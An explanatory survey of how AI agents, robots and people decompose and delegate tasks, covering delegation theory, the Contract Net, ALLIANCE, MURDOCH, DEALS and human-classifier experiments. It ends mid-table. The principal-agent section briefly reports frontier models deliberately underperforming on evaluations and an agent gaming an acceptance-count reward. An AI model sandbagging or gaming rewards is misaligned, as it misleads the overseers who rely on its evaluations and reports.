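# How AI agents split up tasks and delegate them to other agents and to people

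## What a delegating agent has to decide

Delegation means giving someone else a task to do on one's behalf. Managers delegate to staff and clients delegate to lawyers, and computer scientists have studied how programs can delegate to one another since at least the 1990s. The subject has grown with AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps, use tools such as email or a booking site, and pass parts of the work to other agents or to people. Many of them are built on large language models. The delegator hands over the task and the delegatee takes it on, and either can be a person or a program.

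Suppose a lecturer asks an AI assistant to organise a two-day conference for 120 people. She needs a venue, a budget under 20,000 euros, invitations, and a signed contract with the venue's owner. The assistant could do everything itself, or it could act as an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. One sub-agent would then search for halls, another would write to the speakers, and the university's lawyer would read the contract. The assistant would be both the lecturer's delegatee and a delegator, and the hand-overs would form a delegation chain.

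Decomposition is working out the parts of a task and how they depend on each other. For example, invitations can't go out until the venue's date is set. Allocation is deciding who does which part, and reallocation is changing that decision while the work is under way.

### Why delegation is more than decomposition

Decomposition alone produces a to-do list, which the lecturer could work through by herself. The list doesn't specify who may spend the money, or who has to find another hall if the first one becomes unavailable. Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems*, treated delegation as a relation between two agents in which one delegates a goal and the other adopts it. They thought a theory of this relation was necessary because the usual idea of a software agent, as something that acts on somebody's behalf, depends on delegation.

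In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi describe the basic case of delegation, in which agent A needs or likes an action of agent B and includes it in A's own plan. In weak delegation, A expects B to act anyway and so does not plan to do the job itself. B need not know that A is relying on it. For example, if a lecturer orders no lunch because the canteen next door opens at noon, she has weakly delegated lunch to the canteen, which has taken on no duty towards her. Strict delegation requires an agreement, in which B knows that A relies on it, accepts the task and commits itself to A.

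Castelfranchi, in *What is Goal-Delegation*, distinguishes basic delegation from "institutional" delegation, which is usual in organisations and in which the delegator also gives the delegatee authority, resources and some responsibility. An assistant with access to the conference account is a delegatee in this sense. Even the weakest form of delegation involves trust, because A leaves part of its own plan to B and takes the risk that B won't do it. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, call trust "the mental counter-part of delegation".

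### Authority, responsibility and accountability

Authority is the set of permissions and decision rights that a delegatee receives for a task, such as the right to pay a deposit from the conference account or sign the contract. Responsibility is the duty to carry the task out properly. The venue agent, for example, is responsible for finding a hall that seats 120 and fits the budget. Accountability means having to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. If the hall has only 80 seats and the deposit is lost, the lecturer will have to explain this to the head of department and cover the loss from her budget, whichever program made the mistake.

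An agent's authority may not match its duty. A venue agent that must book a hall but has no right to pay a deposit cannot do its job. An invitations agent that holds the password to the lecturer's whole mailbox has far more authority than its duty requires.

Passing a duty on does not free the lecturer of it, at least in the formal logic of Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*. Write R(x, A) for "x is responsible for bringing about A", which simplifies their notation. If x is responsible for y's being responsible, two things follow:

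R(x, R(y, A)) → R(y, A)

R(x, R(y, A)) → R(x, A)

So the delegatee becomes responsible and the delegator remains responsible. Norman and Reed take the principle behind the lower line from the logician Chellas, who drew on an old legal maxim that someone who acts through another has acted himself. Applying that line twice covers a chain of delegation. R(lecturer, R(assistant, R(venue agent, A))) implies R(lecturer, R(venue agent, A)), which implies R(lecturer, A).

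The principle is optional, though, and not every theory leaves that choice open. In the rival theory of Belnap and Perloff, every combination of the agents' choices has to be possible. Chellas showed that R(x, R(y, A)) is then false whenever x and y are different agents, because nobody can guarantee what a truly independent party will do. This assumption of independence fits the lawyer better than it fits a sub-agent whose instructions the assistant writes.

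In ordinary delegation, power and responsibility are transferred together, and the delegatee is expected to accept them. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) describes handing a task to a program as an act that the human alone determines. If so, a sub-agent's reply of "accepted" is poor evidence that a duty has been transferred. It seems safest to treat a program's responsibility as a role, meaning what it is supposed to do, and to hold people and organisations accountable.

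### Whether to delegate

Let V be the value of the finished task. The delegatee succeeds with probability p and costs C to run; the delegator, working alone, succeeds with probability q at a cost of E. Delegating adds a hand-over cost H (writing the specification, passing on files, clearing up misunderstandings) and a cost K for verification, which means checking that the result meets its specification. Delegating then beats doing the work oneself when

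p × V − C − H − K > q × V − E

Suppose a suitable hall is worth 1,000 euros to the conference. The assistant would find one with probability 0.80 at a cost of 100, for an expected net value of 800 − 100 = 700. A specialist venue agent succeeds with probability 0.95 and costs 80, plus 30 for the hand-over and 60 for checking, which gives 950 − 170 = 780, so the assistant should delegate. But if somebody has to visit the hall to check it and the checking cost K rises to 150, the result drops to 690 and the assistant should do the search itself. The break-even checking cost is 140. Coordination overhead, meaning the time and computation spent and the information lost when work is split, can therefore be enough to make a better delegatee the worse choice.

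The inequality leaves out the damage a failure can do. A failed search wastes effort and leaves the lecturer without a hall, but signing the wrong contract can lose far more than the task was worth. Suppose she is deciding whether to let the assistant sign. With a success probability of 0.98 and total costs of 50 euros, having the assistant sign is worth 930 euros. Signing herself, with a success probability of 0.995 and 150 euros of her time, is worth 845 euros. Now suppose a wrong signature commits the university to 15,000 euros. The expected damage is 300 euros if the assistant signs and 75 euros if she does, which lowers the values to 630 and 770 euros, so she should sign.

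In Castelfranchi and Falcone's model, a delegator may also have a threshold of acceptable damage. It refuses to delegate if a failure could exceed that threshold, however unlikely the failure and however large the payoff. This rule can reject delegations with a favorable expected value, but it is easier to defend when the probabilities are guesses, as the 0.98 above certainly is.

### The properties of the task

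Most of these quantities depend more on the task than on the delegatee. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a 2026 Google DeepMind proposal by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, lists eleven task properties, including complexity, duration, required resources and legal or ethical constraints. Seven of the eleven matter most in the conference example.

| Property | In the conference | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
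| Criticality: how bad a failure would be | No venue means no conference; a late reminder email hardly matters | The damage term, and so how much checking is worth paying for |
| Uncertainty: how unclear the inputs, surroundings or odds of success are | Nobody knows how many speakers will accept | The success probability, and how much freedom the delegatee needs |
| Cost: money and computation | Fees for each model call; the lawyer's hours | The cost of execution, and which delegatees are worth considering |
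| Verifiability: how easily someone can check the result | Seat numbers take a minute to check; the quality of a programme does not | The cost of checking |
| Reversibility: whether anyone can undo the effects | A draft invitation against 300 sent ones | How much authority to give, and whether to check before or after the act |
| Need for private context | Speakers' health needs and travel dates | The cost of the hand-over, and whom the delegator can safely tell |
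| Subjectivity: how far success is a matter of taste | The design of the poster | How often the delegatee has to come back and ask |

The properties interact, and a delegator can sometimes change them. If a hall's owner will hold it for 48 hours without charge, an otherwise irreversible booking becomes reversible, so the venue agent can act alone and the assistant can check afterwards. Removing the speakers' names from a list of dietary needs lets the assistant pass it to a caterer it knows little about.

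### Splitting the work and choosing who does it

According to *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), splitting a task efficiently requires knowing the order in which the sub-tasks have to happen and which agent is most capable at each. In the conference example, the budget limits the choice of venue, the venue determines the date, and the invitations need the date, so three agents starting at once would mostly wait or guess. Research on possible speakers can happen in parallel because it doesn't depend on any of these steps.

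The delegator also chooses how much of each part to specify. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish closed delegation, in which the delegatee only executes ("book the main hall for 12 May at 900 euros"), from open delegation, in which it receives a goal and plans how to reach it ("find us somewhere suitable"). Open delegation is often unavoidable because the delegator lacks local, up-to-date knowledge, such as which halls had a cancellation this morning. But if several delegatees each plan their own part of the conference, there may be no one who knows the whole plan.

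Giving an agent initiative also carries a risk, because the better it can solve problems for itself, the more likely it is to do something it was not asked to do. If a lecturer asks a venue agent to book a hall for 120 people, the agent can give literal help by booking exactly that. It can overhelp by also reserving a dinner, or give what Falcone and Castelfranchi call critical help by achieving the requested result in a different way. They call disputes over such unrequested actions collaborative conflicts, because the agent was trying to help.

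To guide the choice of delegatee, Castelfranchi and Falcone compute a degree of trust by multiplying the delegator's confidence in three beliefs: that the delegatee has the opportunity to do the task, has the ability, and will actually do it. Confidence in the last belief is the product of intention and persistence. With illustrative values of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9 for the three beliefs, the degree of trust in the venue agent is about 0.77.

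The economist Oliver Williamson argued that such talk of trust adds nothing to a calculation of risk. He is right about the inequality above, since it uses only the final probability. But when that probability is too low, the separate factors help show what to change. If opportunity is low because every hall in town is full in May, the lecturer should move the date, since a more capable agent would not help much. If ability is low, she needs another agent. Multiplying the factors is harder to justify, because it assumes that they are independent, yet the same paper points out that trusting someone's abilities includes trusting them to create opportunities.

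A delegating agent often has little evidence for these beliefs. Another agent that has booked forty hotel rooms well may or may not be good at booking lecture halls. According to *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, a delegator that counts only evidence from the identical task will almost never have enough to delegate, while one that trusts too readily based on other tasks will get poor results. The problem is greatest with a new agent, which has no record at all. The delegator can also choose a person. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 empirical papers in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*. They credit agents with fast computation and large-scale pattern recognition, and people with understanding of context, ethical judgment and reasoning under uncertainty. They want people to keep the final decision in high-stakes fields such as healthcare and aviation. By the same reasoning, a conference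 contract should go to the lawyer, although much less is at stake.

### Powers, checks and reassignment

A delegatee needs enough authority to finish its task but should preferably have no more. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that even a correctly identified agent can misuse valid authority that is too broad. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) sorts the possible limits by type, and most are useful here. The venue agent may pay deposits only for halls in the city (a condition), only until 1 March (a time limit), and only if the lecturer and the treasurer both approve (joint approval). A limit on depth would stop it from passing its spending rights to other agents.

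Checking the work is itself a task, and Falcone and Castelfranchi list four arrangements for it: the delegator checks, the delegatee checks its own work, a third agent checks, or nobody does. The venue agent's own check may be enough for a list of possible halls. Self-checking is weak for the contract, because an agent that misread the cancellation clause once will probably misread it again, so the lawyer is worth the fee. However, Castelfranchi and Falcone count excessive controls among the drawbacks of too little trust, because such controls take time and interfere with the work.

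When a part goes badly, the delegator can apply the inequality again to the remaining work, leaving out money already spent. Suppose that after two weeks the venue agent has found nothing and its chance of success has fallen to 0.5. Finishing would cost another 40, plus 60 for checking, so keeping the agent is worth 400. A replacement with a 0.9 chance, at the earlier costs of 80, 30 and 60, is worth 730, so the assistant should switch. The 30 for the hand-over may be too low, since the old agent may have three halls on hold and a half-finished negotiation that the new one knows nothing about, but the hand-over would have to cost more than 360 before keeping the old agent became the better choice. It is harder to judge whether the chance has really fallen to 0.5 or the agent is just waiting for an owner to answer an email.

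### The principal-agent problem

Economists call the delegator a principal and the delegatee an agent. A principal-agent problem arises when the two want different things and the principal cannot see everything the agent does. A booking agent that earns commission from a hotel chain may report that no university hall was free, and the lecturer has no easy way to check. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) notes that monitoring and bonding (making the agent put up something it loses if it cheats) reduce the loss but do not eliminate it. The same problem can arise with AI agents that earn no commission. If designers reward an invitations agent for the number of acceptances, it may fill the programme with people who accept everything. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current agents have no hidden agenda, though they cite experiments in which frontier models deliberately underperformed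 on evaluations. They expect the nature of the problem to change once agents routinely act for different owners who do not know each other's aims.

### Fixed rules

Most delegators don't work through all of this for every email. Instead they use a fixed rule, a simple heuristic that someone sets in advance and that doesn't change in response to what happens during the work. Examples are "agent 1 does venues and agent 2 does invitations", "budget, then venue, then invitations" and "always use the strongest model". A fixed rule can contain a condition. "Ask the lecturer before any payment over 500 euros" is still fixed, because it stays the same however well or badly the agents have been doing.

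Such rules take almost no effort to apply, since nobody has to estimate probabilities or keep records on each delegatee. They are predictable, so the lecturer knows beforehand which payments will come to her. They are also easy to audit, because the treasurer needs only the rule and the list of payments to check whether the assistant complied. An adaptive method, which changes the split, the choice of delegatee or the amount of checking as results come in, is harder to audit because the treasurer would also have to reconstruct what the assistant believed at the time.

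Adapting the choice of delegatee to each task is worthwhile only if the benefit exceeds the cost. Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that an agent should stop gathering evidence about a delegatee when the next piece would cost more than it adds to the decision. Suppose that "always use the strongest model" succeeds with probability 0.92, and that comparing the candidates for each task would raise this to 0.95 at a cost of 40 euros. On a task worth 1,000 euros, the comparison adds only 30 euros of expected value, so the fixed rule is better. On a task worth 10,000 euros, it adds 300, so the comparison is worth making.

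## Robots that bid for tasks and take over from failed teammates

A delegator that compares candidates for every task has to find out what each can do. An auction shifts most of this work to the candidates. The delegator announces a task, each interested candidate replies with an estimate of how well it could do the task, and the delegator chooses from the replies. Researchers built such auctions for networks of computers and later for teams of robots, where a robot may break down partway through its task.

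### The Contract Net Protocol

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, described a set of messages that networked computers can use to delegate tasks to each other. He calls the computer that delegates a task the manager and the one that takes it on the contractor. Neither role is permanent, and a contractor can become a manager by splitting its task and announcing the parts. Chains of delegation can therefore form without a central plan.

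Smith's main example is a simulated network that maintains a map of vehicle traffic over a large area. Some of the computers have plenty of processing power but no sensors, while others have sensors but little processing power, so they need to find each other. One hand-over goes like this:

1. Announcement. Computer 25, a manager, broadcasts a "signal" task, which means collecting raw sensor data and extracting features from it. The message includes the manager's position.
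2. Eligibility. The same message restricts bidding to computers that have a sensor and are in area A. It also sets a deadline and lists what a bid must contain: the bidder's position and the name and type of each of its sensors.
3. Bid. Computer 42 receives announcements from several managers and ranks them by distance, because communication with a nearby manager is easier. Just before the nearest manager's deadline, it sends a bid with its position and its three sensors, S1, S2 and T1.
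4. Award. Computer 25 chooses a group of bidders that covers its area with a suitable mix of sensors. Its award to computer 42 specifies sensors S1 and S2.
5. Report. The contractor sends a final report when it finishes. It can also send interim reports, pausing after each result until the manager asks for the next one.
6. Termination. The manager can cancel the contract. The contractor then stops work and cancels any subcontracts it has made.

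The sensor computers choose a manager close by, while the managers choose contractors spread over the area. An earlier bidding system that Smith discusses could not have expressed these criteria, because its bids contained only the amount of free memory on each computer.

If nobody bids, the manager can find out why by announcing the task again and requesting immediate replies of "busy", "ineligible" or "low ranking". If every computer is busy, the manager should wait. If every computer is ineligible, it should loosen its requirements. If the computers rank other tasks higher, the manager can try again later or do the task itself.

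Negotiation takes messages and time, so Smith allows managers to skip it. A manager that has already identified a suitable computer can send it the contract directly, and the computer accepts or refuses. When the network is so busy that most task announcements would get no bids, idle computers can instead announce that they are available. If a contractor fails, its manager can detect this and announce the task again.

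Bidders and managers decide without knowing which tasks or bids will come next, which is one of two weaknesses in the protocol that matter for later work. A computer may commit to a task moments before a much more suitable one appears, and a manager may accept the first satisfactory bid and miss a better one.

The other weakness is that awards are hard to undo without extra messages. Bids are binding, and a computer can have several outstanding at once, so it may win more contracts than it can start. It then works through them in the order they arrived, even if the last one is the most urgent. Smith considered letting computers refuse awards, but this would have added at least one message per transaction. Limiting each computer to one outstanding bid would have left computers idle while they waited for an answer. He described his choices as tentative.

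When a manager terminates a contract, the contractor loses the work it has already done and gets no compensation. This is acceptable when all the computers serve the same goal, but it suits agents with different owners poorly, because a contractor that can lose its work at any moment has reason to charge more or not bid at all.

### Leaving a contract for a set price

*Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol* (Sandholm and Lesser, 1996) proposed a solution in which the contract sets a penalty for each side in advance. Either side can leave by paying its penalty to the other. A very high penalty makes the contract binding in practice, while a side with a penalty of zero can leave freely, as the lecturer can during the free 48-hour hold on a conference hall.

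A contract could instead list what each side owes in every possible future event, but such lists grow very quickly because events can occur in combination. Sometimes only one side can observe an event, and it may lie about what happened. With a set penalty, neither side has to prove why it is leaving.

Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, give an example in which this arrangement makes a deal possible. A delegator that waits will receive an outside offer to do its task at a price between 0 and 100, with every price equally likely, so it expects to pay 50. A delegatee that waits will receive an offer of other work paying between 0 and 110, so it expects to earn 55. No binding contract suits them both, because the delegator won't pay more than 50 and the delegatee won't accept less than 55.

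Now suppose they agree on a price of 52.5, and the delegator must pay 30 to leave the contract while the delegatee must pay 20. Each later sees its own outside offer but not the other's, and the delegatee must decide first whether to leave.

The delegator will leave if it finds someone who charges less than 22.5, because 22.5 plus the penalty of 30 equals the contract price. The probability of this is 0.225. The delegatee might be expected to leave for any offer above 72.5, since 72.5 minus its penalty of 20 is also 52.5. But if it stays, there is a 22.5% chance that the delegator will leave and pay it 30, and it can then take the outside work as well. So it should leave for an offer b only if

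b − 20 > 0.225 × (b + 30) + 0.775 × 52.5

which requires b to be above about 87.

When both sides behave this way, the delegator's expected cost falls from 50 to about 45.8, and the delegatee's expected income rises from 55 to about 61.7. Both do better because each can take an unusually good outside offer, and the penalty at least partly compensates the other side.

The arrangement doesn't always produce the best outcome. When the delegatee's offer is between 72.5 and 87, which happens about 13% of the time, it stays in case the delegator leaves first. If the delegator stays too, the delegatee has missed work that would have paid more even after the penalty. Leaving can also cost the other side more than the one leaving gains. If the delegatee leaves for an offer of 90, it gains 17.5 after paying the penalty. But a delegator whose only alternative costs 100 then pays 80 after receiving the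 penalty of 20, 27.5 more than the contract price.

Agents can spend less computation on bidding if they can leave a contract by paying a penalty. An agent can then bid using a rough estimate, do the full calculation only if it wins, and leave if the contract turns out bad. However, the example assumes that both sides know the range of possible offers and that whichever side leaves actually pays the penalty. Tomašev and colleagues propose reputations and deposits for bidding among AI agents, which could help enforce such penalties.

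### Taking over without an auction

A penalty doesn't help much when the agent given the task has stopped working and can't report it. This is a common problem with robots, which may keep reporting that everything is fine when a wheel is stuck or a camera is dirty.

*ALLIANCE* (Parker, 1998) describes control software for small and medium-sized teams of robots with different abilities. Each robot broadcasts its current activity at regular intervals and chooses its own tasks, partly based on what its teammates report. The robots don't hold auctions or have two-way conversations.

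For every task it can do, a robot keeps a number that Parker calls its motivation. In simplified notation:

m(0) = 0

m(t) = [m(t − 1) + impatience] × needed × free × persisting × unclaimed

Each of the last four factors is either 1 or 0, so any of them can reset the motivation to zero:

- "needed" is 0 if the robot's sensors indicate that the task doesn't need doing;
- "free" is 0 while the robot is busy with a different task;
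- "persisting" is 0 once the robot has decided to give the task up;
- "unclaimed" is 0 at the moment when a teammate first reports working on the task.

When the motivation passes a threshold, the robot starts the task.

Impatience is the amount added to a robot's motivation to do a task at each step. It is high when no teammate reports doing the task and lower when one does. But the lower rate applies only for a limited time, after which the robot ignores the teammate's reports and its motivation rises at the higher rate again.

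For example, let the threshold be 100, the high rate 10 per second, the low rate 2 per second and the time limit 30 seconds. The robot starts an unclaimed task after 10 seconds. If a teammate claims the task at the outset but makes no progress, the robot's motivation reaches 60 after 30 seconds and 100 after 34 seconds, when it takes over. Each teammate can reset the robot's motivation for a task only once, so a teammate that keeps failing and starting again can't block the task forever.

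Acquiescence is the corresponding rule for a robot's own failures. If a robot has worked on a task for a set time without finishing and a teammate has started on it, the robot gives it up. After a second time limit, it stops even if no teammate has taken over, so that it can try something more useful.

Parker illustrates both rules with two robots at a loading dock. Robot A unloads boxes from a truck, and robot B carries them to a conveyor belt. Dirt on A's camera then prevents it from finding the boxes, but A doesn't detect the fault. When boxes stop reaching B, it disregards A's mistaken reports, and its motivation to unload the truck rises until it takes over and A gives up the job.

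In *Adaptive Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Teams*, Parker tested the software on real robots that had to push a long, heavy box across a room. Two wheeled robots stood at opposite ends of the box and took turns pushing it a little. Neither end could be pushed again until the other end had moved.

Parker picked up one robot in the middle of the task and switched it off. After a pause of about 5 to 8 seconds, the other robot drove to the far end, pushed there, and then kept alternating between the two ends. When Parker put the first robot back, its teammate returned to pushing at one end only.

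In a second experiment, Parker replaced one of the wheeled robots with a slower six-legged one. The remaining wheeled robot pushed less often, which kept the box roughly straight. It didn't take over the slower robot's end, because its impatience towards a six-legged teammate rose more slowly. She then removed the wheeled robot as well. The six-legged robot, which had no way of finding the other end of the box, walked away.

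Parker ran the box-pushing task more than 30 times and presents the work as proof of concept. The experiments did not include a team with fixed roles for comparison. Under the task's rules, though, if each robot had been restricted to its own end, switching one off would have stopped the box for good, because the remaining robot would have waited forever for a push at the other end.

The time limits must be long enough that robots don't interrupt teammates that are merely slow, but short enough that the team doesn't keep waiting for a robot that will never finish. Parker also developed a version that learns these settings from experience. She accepted that her robots might lose some efficiency by not agreeing on the division of work beforehand, and thought that combining her approach with negotiation could bring the benefits of both.

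### Auctions with short contracts

MURDOCH, the system described in Gerkey and Matarić's *Sold!* (2002), is a variant of the Contract Net that makes it easier to replace the winning bidder. An auctioneer announces a task to all free robots with the necessary equipment, without addressing any of them by name. The announcement includes a formula for scoring suitability, such as distance to the work. Each robot calculates its score and sends it as a bid. After 1.5 seconds, the auctioneer awards the task to the best bidder for a limited time.

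The auctioneer then monitors progress and renews the contract as long as the work is going well. If the robot doesn't acknowledge a renewal, the auctioneer assumes it has failed and gives the task to another robot. A bad award is much easier to undo than in the original Contract Net, because the auctioneer can let the contract expire if progress is poor.

In one test, seven robots and a desktop computer received random tasks over about three hours, such as tracking a coloured object or pushing small boxes to the edge of the room. The group completed 49 tasks, and the robots recharged their batteries twelve times. Some tasks went undone because every suitable robot was busy or charging. The team exchanged 3,791 messages averaging 36 bytes, or about 137 kilobytes in total, so coordination required sending very little data.

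The other test also involved pushing a box, but this time the two pushing robots couldn't see where the box had to go. A third robot, the watcher, could see the goal. It measured the box's angle and auctioned off the pushes at the left and right ends, each with a 3-second contract.

Gerkey and Matarić ran ten trials in each of four conditions:

| Condition | What the researchers did | Successful trials |
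|---|---|---|
| No failure | Left both pushers running | 9 of 10 |
| Complete failure | Switched one pusher off after about 1.2 metres | 9 of 10 |
| Stuck robot | Cut the power to one pusher's motors but left its communication working | 9 of 10 |
| Failure and recovery | Removed one pusher after about 0.6 metres and returned it after another 1.2 metres | 9 of 10 |

The team moved the box to within half a metre of the goal in 36 of 40 trials. Three of the four failures happened because the box rotated too far, and the fourth because the watcher ended the task too early. Disabling a robot didn't lower the success rate in this sample, but ten trials are very few. Nine successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

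Failures slowed the team down. When one pusher was off, the other had to keep changing ends. The stuck robot caused the longest delay because it continued to bid and report that it was fit to push. The watcher had to notice the lack of movement before it could exclude that robot from further auctions. As in ALLIANCE, a shorter wait lets the team react faster but makes it more likely to dismiss a robot that is actually working.

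Gerkey and Matarić assumed that their robots were honest, but an honest robot can still bid inaccurately, as the stuck robot did. They did not compare MURDOCH with a team in which one robot always pushed the left end and the other the right. With both robots working, such a team would probably have done about as well without auctions. The auctions became valuable when one robot stopped, because the watcher could then offer both ends to the other.

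### Greedy allocation and the optimum

MURDOCH is a greedy method, meaning that it makes the best choice available at each step without considering what comes later. Suppose that two robots have the following values on two tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 10 | 9 |
| Robot B | 9 | 1 |

If the auctioneer offers task 1 first, A wins it with a value of 10. B then gets task 2 with a value of 1, for a total of 11. The best assignment gives task 2 to A and task 1 to B, for a total of 18. If the auctioneer had offered task 2 first, A would have won it, and the same greedy method would have reached 18 by luck.

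The order can even determine whether a task gets done. Three of the robots in the three-hour test had both a camera and a laser range finder. If all three win object-tracking tasks, which don't need a laser, no robot will be available for a guard-duty task that does.

There is a limit to how badly greedy allocation can do when each robot does one task at a time, each task needs only one robot, there is no planning ahead and no value is negative. The first three conditions match categories in a taxonomy of robot task allocation that the same two authors published in 2004. It sorts problems by whether a robot can do several tasks at once, whether a task needs several robots, and whether the assignment covers future tasks.

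If all the tasks are known at the start and the method always picks the most valuable remaining pair of robot and task, it achieves at least half the value of the best assignment. Each pair it picks blocks at most two pairs from the best assignment, one that uses the same robot and one that uses the same task. Neither blocked pair can be worth more than the picked pair, because the method always picks the most valuable pair remaining, so the best assignment is worth at most twice the greedy one. Changing the two 9s in the table to 9.99 and the 1 to 0 gives a greedy total of 10 against a best total of 19.98, which is just over half.

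When tasks arrive one at a time and no robot can change tasks, the guarantee falls to one third, and it holds only if the values behave like distances. Without such a condition, there is no guarantee. Suppose robot A is worth 1 on the first task and 1,000 on the second, while robot B is worth nothing on either. The greedy method uses A on the first task and gets a total of 1 instead of 1,000.

The condition is that A's value on the new task can't exceed the sum of A's value on the earlier task, B's value on the earlier task and B's value on the new one. Suppose the best assignment would use A for the new task, but A is already busy with the earlier one, so the greedy method uses B. Both robots were free when the earlier task arrived and the greedy method chose A, so B's value on that task was no higher than A's. A's value on the new task is therefore at most twice what the greedy method obtained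 on the earlier task, plus what it obtains on the new one. Each earlier task is counted this way only once, because the best assignment uses each robot only once. Adding these limits across all tasks shows that the best assignment is worth at most three times the greedy one.

Reassigning tasks can recover some of the loss. In the table, moving A to task 2 when that task arrives and giving task 1 to B raises the total from 11 to 18. The switch is worthwhile if travel, lost work and any penalty for leaving a contract add up to less than 7.

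For a small problem like this, a central computer could easily find the best assignment if it had all the values. But Gerkey and Matarić point out that finding an optimum would require collecting accurate data from every robot and controlling the team centrally. When tasks need several robots or each robot needs a schedule, calculating the optimum also becomes impractical for large teams. In *Auction-Based Multi-Robot Routing*, Koenig, Kleywegt and colleagues (2005) analysed a variety of bidding rules and team objectives and showed that auctions can still offer guarantees for teams of robots that divide up a set of destinations.

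### Passing tasks between language-model agents

Agents built on language models face a similar allocation problem when many tasks arrive at once. In *DEALS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each agent decides whether to keep a task or forward it to a neighbouring agent, without an auction or a central orchestrator. Each agent tells its neighbours how many tasks of each type it has waiting or in progress, and how often it has succeeded at that type.

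Let B be an agent's backlog and q its success rate on a type of task. Agent i gives its neighbour j the score

score = B(i) − B(j) + V × (q(j) − q(i))

where V determines how much success matters compared with waiting time. The agent forwards the task if the highest score among its neighbours exceeds a set margin. Suppose agent i has 6 coding tasks and succeeds at half of them, while its neighbour has 4 and succeeds at 90%. With V set to 10 and a margin of 1, the score is 2 + 4 = 6, so agent i forwards the task. If the neighbour had 11 coding tasks, the score would be −5 + 4 = −1, and agent i would keep it.

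This calculation takes little compute because it needs no extra calls to a language model. An agent can also solve part of a task and return the rest to the queue, which may pass it to another agent. A limit on the number of hand-overs prevents tasks from circulating forever.

Huang and colleagues report that their system had the highest average accuracy of the methods they compared and completed 4.7 to 22.7 times as many tasks in a given time. It is hard to tell how much of that speed comes from better allocation, because each agent can work on several tasks at once, which would also speed up a team with fixed assignments. They also found that using success rates together with backlogs gave more accurate answers than backlogs alone. That supports matching tasks to abilities, but both rules are adaptive, so the comparison doesn't measure the gain over a fixed assignment.

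Unlike ALLIANCE and MURDOCH, the system can also keep sending work to an agent that has failed. It learns each agent's success rate during a warm-up period, when it checks the answers, and afterwards updates only the backlogs. If an agent then loses access to a tool it needs and starts quickly returning wrong answers, its backlog will shrink while its recorded success rate stays the same, so its neighbours will send it more work. A robot watching a box can see that the box hasn't moved, but to catch this failure someone would have to keep checking the agents' answers after the warm-up, which would take extra work.

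## People and an image classifier handing work to each other

A stuck robot can bid too high because it hasn't detected that it is stuck. People can make a similar mistake when deciding whether to keep a task, because they have to judge their own chance of success as well as the other party's. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues compared delegation in both directions between people and an image classifier, a program that assigns a photograph to a category, in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022). The detailed results are in their working paper, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019).

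### Delegation in both directions

The researchers took 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. For each photograph, participants chose from ten answers illustrated with example pictures. The classifier was Inception v3, a neural network that gives each category a score, used as an estimate of the probability that the category is correct.

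The first experiment had 449 participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs. They earned 50 cents plus 5 cents for each correct answer. One group of 149 worked alone. A second group of 154 could also press a button to delegate an image to the classifier. They knew how accurate the classifier was overall but couldn't see its answer, and they earned the 5 cents if that answer was right.

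To test the opposite direction, the researchers had a third group of 146 people classify all 100 images without the button. They then calculated what would have happened if the classifier had passed some images to each person. The classifier kept an image if its highest score for that image was at least 0.717, the average accuracy of the people working alone. Otherwise, the person's answer counted.

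| Who classified the images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| Classifier alone | 77.0% |
| People who could delegate to the classifier | 74.0% |
| Classifier that could delegate to people | 87.0% |

The small difference between people with and without the button was not statistically significant. Giving every image to the classifier would have been 3 percentage points more accurate than letting people choose.

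When the classifier did the delegating, accuracy was 10 points higher than under that fixed rule. Only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the classifier alone, so even weak partners usually helped. If every image had gone to whichever of the two would get it right, accuracy would have reached 89.9%, so the simple threshold achieved most of the possible gain. The exact threshold mattered little, because accuracy stayed above 84% for any value between 0.65 and 0.81.

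To get this gain, people have to classify the images that the classifier passes on. The experiment couldn't show how they would feel about receiving only those images, because participants classified the whole set and the researchers selected the relevant answers afterwards. Fügener and colleagues suggest that difficult images might be more interesting than routine ones. An employer who let a classifier assign cases to staff would have to comply with legal limits on software that manages workers.

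### Why people delegated the wrong images

The classifier's scores were a good guide to its accuracy. Its highest score for each image averaged 0.769, and it classified 77 of the 100 images correctly. A low score was therefore a useful sign that a person might do better.

People could judge difficulty only when an image was fairly easy. Among the 59 images that at least 70% of people working alone had classified correctly, participants delegated the harder ones more often. Among the other 41, difficulty had no clear relation to how often they delegated. Fügener and colleagues attribute this to a lack of metaknowledge, or knowing what one knows.

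In a second experiment, 453 people rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. The fitted trends show how little these ratings varied among the hard images:

| Share of people who got the image right when working alone | Average certainty in the second experiment |
|---|---|
| 95% | 3.7 |
| 75% | 3.0 |
| 60% | 2.9 |
| 20% | 2.8 |

People felt almost as sure about an image that four out of five would get wrong as about one that most would get right. They consistently delegated more of the images they felt unsure about, so they were not avoiding the classifier. The problem was that their confidence was a poor guide to which hard images they would get wrong.

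Participants were still more accurate when they were more certain. On the images they kept, they were right 43% of the time at certainty 1, 52% at certainty 2, 68% at certainty 3 and 87% at certainty 4. Since the classifier was right 77% of the time, it would be sensible to delegate every image below certainty 4. When they decided for themselves, participants delegated only 13% of the images.

### Attempts to improve people's choices

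The second experiment tested that rule. The researchers explained it to one group and enforced it for another by having the computer delegate any image with a certainty below 4.

| Condition | Images delegated | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

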